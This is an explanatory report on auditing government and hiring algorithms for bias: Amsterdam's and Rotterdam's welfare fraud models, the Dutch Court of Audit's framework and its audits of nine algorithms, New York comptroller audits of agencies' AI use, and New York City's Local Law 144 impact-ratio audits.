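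The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that represents people on welfare. Officials first presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021. Its criticism led them to reduce the number of inputs and exclude age, a more concrete contribution than any reported from Deloitte. But in March 2022, the Council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The Council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

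Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But part of their objection was that even a perfectly fair model would have scored every applicant to find a few offenders, which no bias test could resolve. Other recipients may feel the same way. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI, using Smart Check as an example. In the study, even a right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly.

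Amsterdam's elected councillors had less influence than the Participation Council. The councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the city council instead of asking it to decide.

### The decision to stop

After the pilot, de Koning's team could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later explained that it would have been hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, in addition to Deloitte's fee.

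Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objects that going back was also a decision and that it left the existing bias in place. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Its register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. The entry still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment, but doesn't give the pilot's results.

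### Rotterdam's two audits

Rotterdam's model scored about 30,000 people who were already on welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018. Each year, the city selected the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average, for re-examination. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, the mayor and aldermen describe the re-examination as a periodic interview that mostly turns up mistakes people can correct, and they insist it is not a fraud investigation. Reporters heard of harsher treatment, in which investigators went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

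Two auditors examined the model within about two months of each other. Concern Auditing, the city's internal audit unit, reported first, in February 2021, at the request of a director in the welfare department. According to the city's account, which a junior minister relayed to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2021), the unit found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. The inputs contained no protected traits such as nationality, the data did not show people's names, and staff screened the results to avoid unnecessary re-examinations.

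In April 2021, the city's independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) published a much more critical report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It covered the city's use of algorithms in general, with the welfare model as an example. Nobody had overall responsibility for the algorithms, and the city had no complete list of them and did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. The auditors could not trace how the welfare model's developers had made their ethical choices, and people the model selected could not find out what part it had played.

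The Court of Audit also warned that the model could produce biased results through proxies such as low literacy, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. People who struggle to read Dutch are more likely to come from abroad, so a model that raises their scores will select more migrants even if it has no information about nationality. In reply, the minister agreed that such inputs can cause bias and mentioned spoken Dutch as a similar proxy for origin.

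The internal auditors had been reassured that nationality was not an input, while the Court of Audit asked which other inputs could act as proxies for it. The two reports differed less on other points. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), both called for more transparency and a clear explanation of how the developers prevented bias.

### How the city responded

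Rotterdam accepted all six of the Court of Audit's recommendations but did not immediately stop using the model. The trade union federation FNV (2021) and Platform Burgerrechten, a civil rights group, complained that the city had carried on as before, and asked the city council to halt the model until somebody had shown that such profiling could be lawful. When members of parliament asked the minister to stop the model, he replied that municipalities were themselves responsible for obeying the law.

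In July 2021, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) drew up rules for high-risk algorithms and planned for an algorithm expert and an advisory board. A later Gemeente Rotterdam evaluation found that staff awareness was still too low, that people had done a lot but recorded little of it, and that the position of the internal auditors needed more work. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes the Court of Audit's second report, which the council requested, as considerably milder.

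Rotterdam last used the model in 2021. It is uncertain how much the Court of Audit contributed to this. The city later told reporters that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, despite changing the inputs four times. It then began work on a successor that it would train only on data from people it had picked at random for re-examination. This was a good idea, since the old training data also included people officials had investigated after anonymous tips or in campaigns against particular groups. By September 2023, the city had paused that project too.

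### What journalists learned from the model

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining Rotterdam's model. The city eventually released the model and its code. It refused to hand over the training data but sent charts of the data in a web file, and the reporters discovered that the file's code contained real people's records, without their names. The released model and code, together with this accidental disclosure, gave the reporters white-box access.

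The reporters made two copies of the data that differed in only one trait and compared the scores. In one copy everyone was a man, for example, and in the other everyone was a woman. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women. When the reporters changed all the inputs about command of Dutch, the model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch. The Court of Audit had identified language as a possible source of bias, and the reporters could now measure its effect.

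They also found that gender and marital status were among the model's 315 inputs. Dutch equal treatment law protects both, so the earlier assurance about protected traits had been misleading at best. Age had the largest influence, and young people received higher scores. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article from the same investigation, reports that the model also used 54 assessments by caseworkers, including their opinions of a person's appearance and attitude. The model registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The city's code also contained a bias test that officials had never run, though they had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented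 among the highest scores. The councillor Richard Moti had nevertheless insisted in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model performed 50 per cent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the results, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 per cent of cases, so a 50 per cent improvement would raise the rate to about 31 per cent. That is a real gain, but more than two thirds of the people the model selected would still have had no irregularities.

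The journalists did not know which people in the training data had broken the rules, so they could use only the first of the four measures in Amsterdam's table, how often the model flagged different groups. They could not tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. The training data were also unrepresentative, because about half of the people in them had broken a rule.

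### What each auditor could see and decide

Amsterdam's team had the best evidence. It knew the model, the applicants and the results of the investigations, and it could change the model before anyone was harmed. The team would have continued for another year, but the decision whether to continue belonged to a politician who had publicly promised fairness and would have to defend the results to the council.

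Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists got some of this evidence by designing tests for the city to run and receiving the totals. The tests gave them all four fairness measures, which they had lacked in Rotterdam, and exposed the bias against parents. The city could have supplied false numbers, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its own analysis, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation.

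Rotterdam's Court of Audit could examine the whole organisation and publish its criticism even if the city objected. It could only recommend changes, and its warning about low literacy described a risk but gave no error rates for different groups. It still asked a better question than the internal auditors had, namely whether language might be a proxy for origin. Asking this required little technical access, only a list of the inputs.

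Neither examination properly addressed whether the model should exist. Amsterdam's criteria came closest by requiring the model to outperform the caseworkers, but they didn't cover whether the city should keep looking for suspicious applicants. The Rotterdam recommendations concerned responsibility, transparency and fairness in existing and future algorithms. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten objected that the Court of Audit's guidelines dealt mainly with the accuracy of the data, not with whether a city may put its citizens on risk lists. They wanted officials to help people avoid mistakes in their paperwork. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

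By January 2023, Rotterdam was using a simpler method, random selection, to choose people for re-examination. On the figures above, 1,000 random interviews would uncover about 210 irregularities, and 1,000 interviews chosen by the old model about 315. Random selection would therefore call in about 100 more people with nothing to correct, but it would give everyone the same chance of an invitation, whatever their age, sex or command of Dutch.

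## Public audit offices and government algorithms

Rotterdam's Court of Audit could criticise the city's welfare model without the city's approval because it is a public audit office. Such an office checks how a government spends public money and whether its programmes work, then reports to the elected assembly and the public. Most countries have a national audit office, and many cities, states and provinces have their own. These offices have had to learn to examine algorithms because governments now use algorithms to award benefits, address fines and decide whom to check. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the audit offices' international association, auditors had few guidelines for judging whether a government used algorithms responsibly and lawfully.

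The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote its own criteria and applied them to individual algorithms. The New York State Comptroller has instead examined the rules and records that agencies use to manage AI.

### Independence without the power to give orders

An audit office's independence usually comes from a constitution. Under the Dutch constitution, the government appoints members of the Court of Audit until retirement age, from candidates that the House of Representatives nominates, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot replace the people who signed it. In New York, voters elect the Comptroller, who audits the governor's agencies. The current Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, therefore does not owe his job to the governor, though he still depends on public opinion.

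Public audit offices get access mainly through legislation, which entitles them to see an agency's records. This right is less useful if the agency has no records of how an algorithm works, perhaps because the supplier keeps the details to itself.

Neither office can order an agency to fix an algorithm or switch it off. Ministers and agency heads decide how to run their organisations, and they answer to elected politicians for those decisions. An auditor who made those decisions would later have to audit the results. The offices rely on publicity instead. A member of parliament can question a minister about a critical report, and DiNapoli can ask legislators to change the law.

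### The Dutch Court writes the criteria

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry about its algorithms and received dozens of examples. Most were simple, such as a decision tree for determining whether the owner of a listed building qualifies for a grant. Officials at almost every ministry wanted more uniform terms and quality standards. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many government organisations (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022).

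The framework has five perspectives. This table paraphrases questions from it, and the last column gives examples of evidence that could answer them.

| Perspective | Sample question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? | A contract that covers the algorithm's purpose, monitoring and liability |
| Model and data | Does the agency make sure that the design of the model does not create bias? | A comparison of the algorithm's results for different groups |
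| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the effect on data protection, where the law requires it? | The completed assessment |
| IT general controls | Does the agency change access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs? | A list of user accounts to compare with staff records |
| Ethics | Can a person check the algorithm's decisions? | A procedure for manual review, and letters that tell applicants how to object |

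The Court attached four ethical principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability with transparency) to questions under the other headings instead of listing ethics questions separately. There are eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and data, and 15 on privacy, plus others on IT.

The Court tried the framework on three algorithms before using it to pass judgement. One recommended extra checks on people's applications, one assessed whether physical objects met legal standards, and one used facial recognition to admit people to a building. For two of the three, the agencies could not prove they had IT risks under control. The Court also found that one agency had not stored certain data because of privacy law, so the auditors could not check the data after the algorithm had run. The framework requires both privacy and auditability, which can conflict in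 this way.

Because the Court wrote the criteria together with the organisations it was going to audit, an agency could have pressed for requirements it already met. If any did, it had little success, since most of the algorithms the Court later examined failed. Consultation also helped the agencies prepare, as they knew the criteria almost 16 months before the Court published its verdicts. Many of the requirements were not new, because the Court had drawn on privacy law, an international security standard and the government's own security rules.

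The framework's main weakness is that it has auditors check the data for "undesirable" bias without specifying a metric or an acceptable gap. An auditor could not have used it to decide which of the four fairness measures to apply to Amsterdam's welfare model. Leaving this open is reasonable, because an unelected auditor should perhaps not decide how much inequality a society tolerates, but it also lets an agency satisfy the auditor by choosing a measure that suits it.

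### How the Court selected and judged nine algorithms

*Algoritmes getoetst* ("algorithms tested"), published by the Algemene Rekenkamer in 2022, is the full report of the second audit. The Court looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because it deliberately chose risky cases, the Court warned readers not to generalize to the whole government.

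The algorithms also had to be in use, which excluded one of the most controversial, a risk model that the tax administration's benefits department had used to decide which applications its staff should check by hand. The department stopped using it in July 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. An audit limited to current systems can prevent future harm, but someone else has to investigate the harm already done by abandoned systems.

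The Court asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and supply documents as proof. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then discussed the ratings with the rest of the team. The organisation could respond and send more evidence before the rating became final. An ineffective safeguard normally meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or some other measure reduced it. The Court summarised the results under twelve main elements, such as monitoring, bias in the data and backups. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any one of them.

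| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they may need to check | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' applications for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
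| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration service | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several counts |
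| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The collection agency, for example, gets car owners' details from the national vehicle authority so that it can send them speeding fines. It had a written agreement with the authority on service quality and regularly monitored availability, performance and faults. The Court concluded from such cases that a government can use algorithms responsibly.

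A passing audit result covers only the agency's control of its own algorithm. When the Benefits Intelligence Agency alerts a municipality to a welfare payment, the municipality decides whether to write a letter or send investigators to someone's home. A careless investigation could harm that person even if the agency made no mistakes.

### Weak access controls

Six of the organisations did not know whether only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. At the Social Insurance Bank, for instance, someone who could change the code might change decisions about people's pensions. The Algemene Rekenkamer wants agencies to restrict this power to a few employees, put every change through a fixed procedure and log who did what. Some agencies pointed to their organisation-wide IT rules, but the Algemene Rekenkamer considered these too generic to protect a particular algorithm.

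The Court passed the three organisations with good access controls and failed the six with weak ones, so it would have reached the same verdicts by examining access controls alone. The overall result, three passes out of nine, is therefore poor evidence of whether the algorithms were fair. The Court had found similar IT problems in all kinds of government systems for years.

Most of the organisations did not check whether their algorithms produced skewed results for particular groups, and some lacked the expertise to do so. The Court said that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms. It had not demonstrated any either, because it relied on documents, interviews and what its auditors observed during those interviews. It did not measure the algorithms' error rates itself, which the journalists had tried to do for the welfare models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam.

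The pandemic support scheme shows what an agency can miss without such measurements. If the Enterprise Agency's model gave an application a low risk score, the business received its money within five days and no official looked at the case. Applications with a high score went to an official. Only an official could refuse an application, but a business wrongly given a high score still faced a delay. The agency used its experience to improve the model but did not analyse how the awards differed from the applications, so it could not tell whether it was approving and refusing the right ones.

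### The passport-photo algorithm

The National Office for Identity Data had hired an outside company to develop and run the algorithm that checks passport photographs. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that this could lead to discrimination, for example if the algorithm rejected photographs of people of a certain nationality more often. The office had not assessed the consequences for data protection either.

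The office could still run some checks without these contract terms. It could collect photographs that its own experts consider acceptable, from people with different skin tones, submit them to the algorithm and count the rejections. *Gender Shades* exposed faults in commercial face-analysis services with a similar test and no help from their makers. The office would not learn why the algorithm rejected a face, but it would know whether it had a problem to raise with the supplier.

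The Migration service had also outsourced its algorithm without settling who was responsible for what. In both cases, the Court's right of access was of limited use because the government had not secured the same right for itself.

### The police system

The police's Criminality Anticipation System learns from past data to predict where and when incidents are likely. The police did not check it for bias and had not done a privacy impact assessment. They had also collected nationality data that the system did not use in its calculations.

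With such a system, old police habits can look like facts about crime. For example, if two districts each have 100 drug deals per month and each police patrol notices one deal, a force that has always sent 30 patrols to district A and 10 to district B will record 30 deals in A and 10 in B. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded deals will recommend sending three quarters of them to A. The next month's records will seem to confirm this, so the police will never learn from them that the districts have the same number of deals.

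In June 2022 the justice minister answered questions about this (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She argued that the algorithm uses information that does not depend on the police's own activity, which limits how far it can reinforce any police bias. The police used the system against burglary, vandalism and drug dealing, among other offences. The minister's argument is convincing for burglary, because victims usually report it, but weaker for drug dealing, since neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to call the police. A bias check, which the Court had found missing, would show how much of the problem remains.

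A dispute followed over the Court's criteria. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), two members of parliament asked the minister about the claim that the Court should have judged the police by the Dutch Police Data Act instead of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The objection shows the risk of applying one general framework to very different organisations. Even if it is correct, it affects only the privacy findings. The police would still have had no check for bias, and European rules on police data also call for an impact assessment when the risk to people is high.

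### The government's response

The state secretary for digitisation replied to the Court's draft a week before publication, in Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022). According to the Court's summary, she considered the verdict firm and promised to work with the ministries on the shortcomings. She had also asked their chief information officers and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. She concluded from their answers that the organisations had the risks sufficiently under control for now.

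The six algorithms therefore stayed in use on the advice of the government's own officials, after an outside auditor had found the organisations' evidence inadequate. The division of powers works this way, and the decision was not necessarily bad. The Court warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. Without its old risk model, for example, the benefits department needed more staff to check applications. People also depend on getting their pensions and housing benefit on time, which is a good reason to repair those systems while they run. The case for keeping the police system running is less obvious, because commanders can plan patrols without it.

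Several of the organisations rejected some or all of the Netherlands Court of Audit's conclusions. The reactions of the police and the Migration service particularly worried the Court because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. She coordinates digital policy across the government, but both organisations answer to another minister. The Court could only suggest that this minister ask them to deal with the risks.

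The Court made four recommendations. Two of them, on agreements with suppliers and on IT controls, repeated recommendations from 2021. The new ones were to check for bias throughout an algorithm's design and use, and to make ministers pay attention to algorithms when they supervise public bodies outside their ministries. The Court promised to follow the government's progress on all four.

### The 2024 survey

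Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined many more systems in less depth. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations reported using or having used. Most organisations (88 per cent) used no more than three. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 systems, and the Court concluded that the government did not know whether many of them worked as intended.

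Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the national Algorithm Register, which the government had set up after the childcare benefits scandal. The gap is less serious than it looks, because 167 of the systems were still experiments. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) gives the number in regular use as 120. Even if every registered system was in regular use, the register covered less than a fifth of that number.

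The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, so an agency can avoid a lot of work by deciding that its system is not one of them. Ewout Irrgang of the Court told the broadcaster NOS that he was concerned about this. Most of the systems were classified as "minimal risk", but the Court pointed out that they could still endanger people's privacy.

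The survey relied on the organisations' own reports, so it cannot show how many systems they left out or misclassified. The 2022 audit examined evidence closely, but for only nine algorithms. An audit office could combine the two methods by drawing a random sample of the systems that agencies call low-risk and checking whether they are.

### New York City: no common rules

DiNapoli's office began with an audit of four New York City agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2022: the police, the education department, the buildings department and the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates child abuse. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), the main conclusion was that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that each agency had improvised its own approach.

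An outside evaluation is of little use to an agency that has not read the results or decided how accurate the tool needs to be. The police department told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated its facial recognition tool, but the auditors saw no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or set an accuracy standard.

The city required agencies to report some of their algorithms, but the reports had gaps. In 2020, agencies reported 23 tools to the city, of which 16 appeared in the public report. The education department did not report software that creates personalised lesson plans. The buildings department said it used no AI, but it allowed private inspectors to use AI when examining building fronts. It did not think it was responsible for overseeing this, so it did not know which tools the inspectors used.

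The Administration for Children's Services was the only agency that kept detailed records of its AI tools, and it showed the auditors that it took steps against bias. One of its models selects investigations for extra internal review, giving priority to children most likely to suffer severe harm. As in the Dutch audit, the auditors could confirm that the agency had safeguards, but this did not establish that the model treats families fairly.

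### New York State: no regular checks

In April 2025, DiNapoli published an audit of four state agencies: the Office for the Aging, the prisons department, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the transport department. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), an article on the news site FingerLakes1, none had periodically reviewed its AI systems for accuracy or fairness, and none had trained its staff in the risks of AI. Only the DMV had a policy that required reviews, but it lacked specific procedures for carrying them out. The DMV disputed some of the findings and said it had procedures for testing its document-processing system.

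The missing reviews mattered most in the prisons department, which uses AI to monitor prisoners' telephone calls. The department had no formal plan to reduce bias or measure how often the system was wrong. The vendor claimed to have dealt with bias, but the auditors could not verify this. If the system makes more errors with some accents, for example, prisoners with those accents could face unfair suspicion, and the department would not have the figures to detect this.

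The Office for the Aging had given lonely older people a voice-activated AI companion. The office had no internal process for reviewing the device, and its contract did not protect users' data. It at first told the auditors that it had not known about the state's AI policy and that the policy did not apply to it.

Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the state's AI policy contained only two sentences on managing bias and left agencies to decide what counted as responsible use. The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which wrote the policy, had no inventory of the state's AI systems more than a year after issuing it. DiNapoli made seven recommendations and said he would propose a law requiring regular independent audits of state agencies' AI.

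The DMV had also exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, saying it was not AI. According to Government Technology, ITS had determined that it was. Like the Dutch agencies with an incentive to call their systems low-risk, the DMV could avoid the rules by classifying its software differently. An auditor who starts from the agency's own list of AI systems will miss such cases.

### What changed after the state audit

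ITS updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings and published the state's first AI inventory at the end of the year. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any AI that directly affected the public. They listed 19 programs, from Google Translate to the Office for the Aging's companion robots. ITS had not independently validated the entries.

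DiNapoli's auditors had predicted that the inventory would be incomplete, and Zou confirmed this by comparing the inventory with contracts and public announcements. It omitted the DMV's facial recognition, although the department had used it since 2010 and the auditors had specifically mentioned it months earlier. The State Police did not appear at all. Some omissions may be legitimate, because agencies can ask to withhold a system for privacy or safety reasons. But ITS did not say how many had done so, and outsiders cannot tell whether a system was withheld for those reasons or left out by mistake.

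In June 2026, ITS changed its policy again, removing a rule that had required some agencies to assess the risks of their AI tools jointly with ITS. Agencies now assess these risks largely on their own. ITS's director, Dru Rai, had told legislators in February that his office was there to help but that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". Agencies should answer for the systems they use, but the auditors had found that they lacked the training and guidance to judge such risks, and joint assessments were one way to make up for that. ITS says it has since provided more training and documentation.

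### The follow-up in New York City

On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on the city's agencies. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023. It still had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for ensuring the quality of their data and no system for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

The city had made some progress by setting up a steering committee, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI and starting to develop a risk assessment process. It had also worked on defining AI, though there was still no consensus on what the term covered. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) explains that some of the risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesman replied that the latest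 annual report, in March 2026, had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both.

Part of the delay is political. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms officer in 2019, but his successor, Eric Adams, abolished it in 2022 and moved the work to a new technology office. Zohran Mamdani has since replaced Adams. The Comptroller can document the work each administration leaves undone, but he cannot make the next one complete it. The same limit applies to his later audit of how the city enforces its law on hiring algorithms.

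The City Council can do more, because it makes the city's laws. In 2025, it required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' algorithms, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office. By the end of August, City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work.

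## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on its rules. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

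These are commissioned audits, since the employer or the software's vendor picks and pays the auditor. But unlike SMACTR and the Dutch audit framework, the city's rules specify the metric, so the company being audited cannot pick the fairness measure that makes its product look best.

### The tools and employers the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that gives a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion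 reached in another way.

Whether a tool meets this definition depends as much on how the employer uses it as on the software itself. Suppose two firms buy the same program, which scores CVs from 1 to 100. One interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score a weight of 30 per cent, and a recruiter's rating and a written test 35 per cent each. It needs no audit, although the score could still keep many applicants from getting an interview. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

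The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York office, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It applies to early screening as well as the final choice, which matters because employers most need software for early screening. The hospital group NYU Langone Health wrote in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's web page for the rule, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. However, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law does not cover software that looks for potential candidates and invites them to apply, so a tool that never invites older women, for instance, would not have to be audited.

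### Auditors, publication and penalties

Nobody who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool may audit it. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, because DCWP allows a vendor to commission an audit of its own tool. Auditors do not need DCWP's approval. One member of the public objected to this before the city adopted the rule, pointing out that auditors may favour large clients and that the financial industry has rules for its auditors as well as for its banks.

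Employers must post the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date they began using the tool. They must also post the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. This information must stay online until six months after the employer last uses the tool. Applicants who live in the city must receive at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualities it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

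The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, reports that DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law is unclear on whether the city should count violations by system, applicant or job advertisement.

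The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish very poor results, keep using the tool and still comply. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor first calculates the selection rate for each demographic group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the rates are 50 and 40 per cent. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio, which is 0.8 for women (0.40 ÷ 0.50) and 1 for men.

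The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, or 80 per cent test, from American federal guidelines on employee selection. A ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and one fewer success among them would put it below the threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether the ratio is above or below 0.8, it does not establish on its own whether there was illegal discrimination.

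The rule also does not account for chance. If men and women had the same underlying prospects, a gap of ten or more between groups of 100 would still occur about 18 per cent of the time. With groups of 10,000, the same ratio of 0.8 would almost certainly reflect a real difference.

Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. DCWP illustrates this with an invented tool that assessed 2,571 people. The women's ratio is 0.979, and no racial group's ratio is below 0.84. The only ratio below 0.8 is in the combined table, where Native American women have 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left out their ratio, because the rule allows this for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary would still have to give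 the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. This exception avoids unreliable figures, but it affects the smallest minorities most.

### Tools that give scores

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share is the group's scoring rate, and the auditor compares scoring rates in the same way as selection rates.

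In DCWP's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The women's ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But in the table that combines sex with race and ethnicity, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because 25 per cent of them scored above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure is uncertain. Even with these results, the law would allow an employer to publish the table and keep using the tool.

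The median is also a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, and the employer does not have to publish it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, therefore want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores. Before the city adopted the rule, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned that scores clustered around two values could make the metric misleading.

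### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much leaving them out could change the results.

Suppose that 30 more people apply in the first example and none of them states their sex. Gerchick and colleagues assume that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, then consider the two extremes, in which the tool selects none of them or all of them. The group's true selection rate then lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*), where *s* is the number of known members the tool selected, *n* is the total number of known members, and *x* is the number of people with missing data. The men's rate stays at 50 per cent.

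| Assumption about the 30 unknowns | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All are women, and none advances | 40 ÷ 130 = 30.8% | 0.62 |
| All are women, and all advance | 70 ÷ 130 = 53.8% | 1.08 |

The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for women or a slight advantage. (In the last row, women would be the most selected group, so an auditor following the city's definition would give them a ratio of 1 and the men 0.93.)

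Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that all 30 are unlikely to be women. If 15 are women and the men's rate is again held at 50 per cent, the women's ratio lies between 0.70 and 0.96. This range is narrower but still extends below 0.8.

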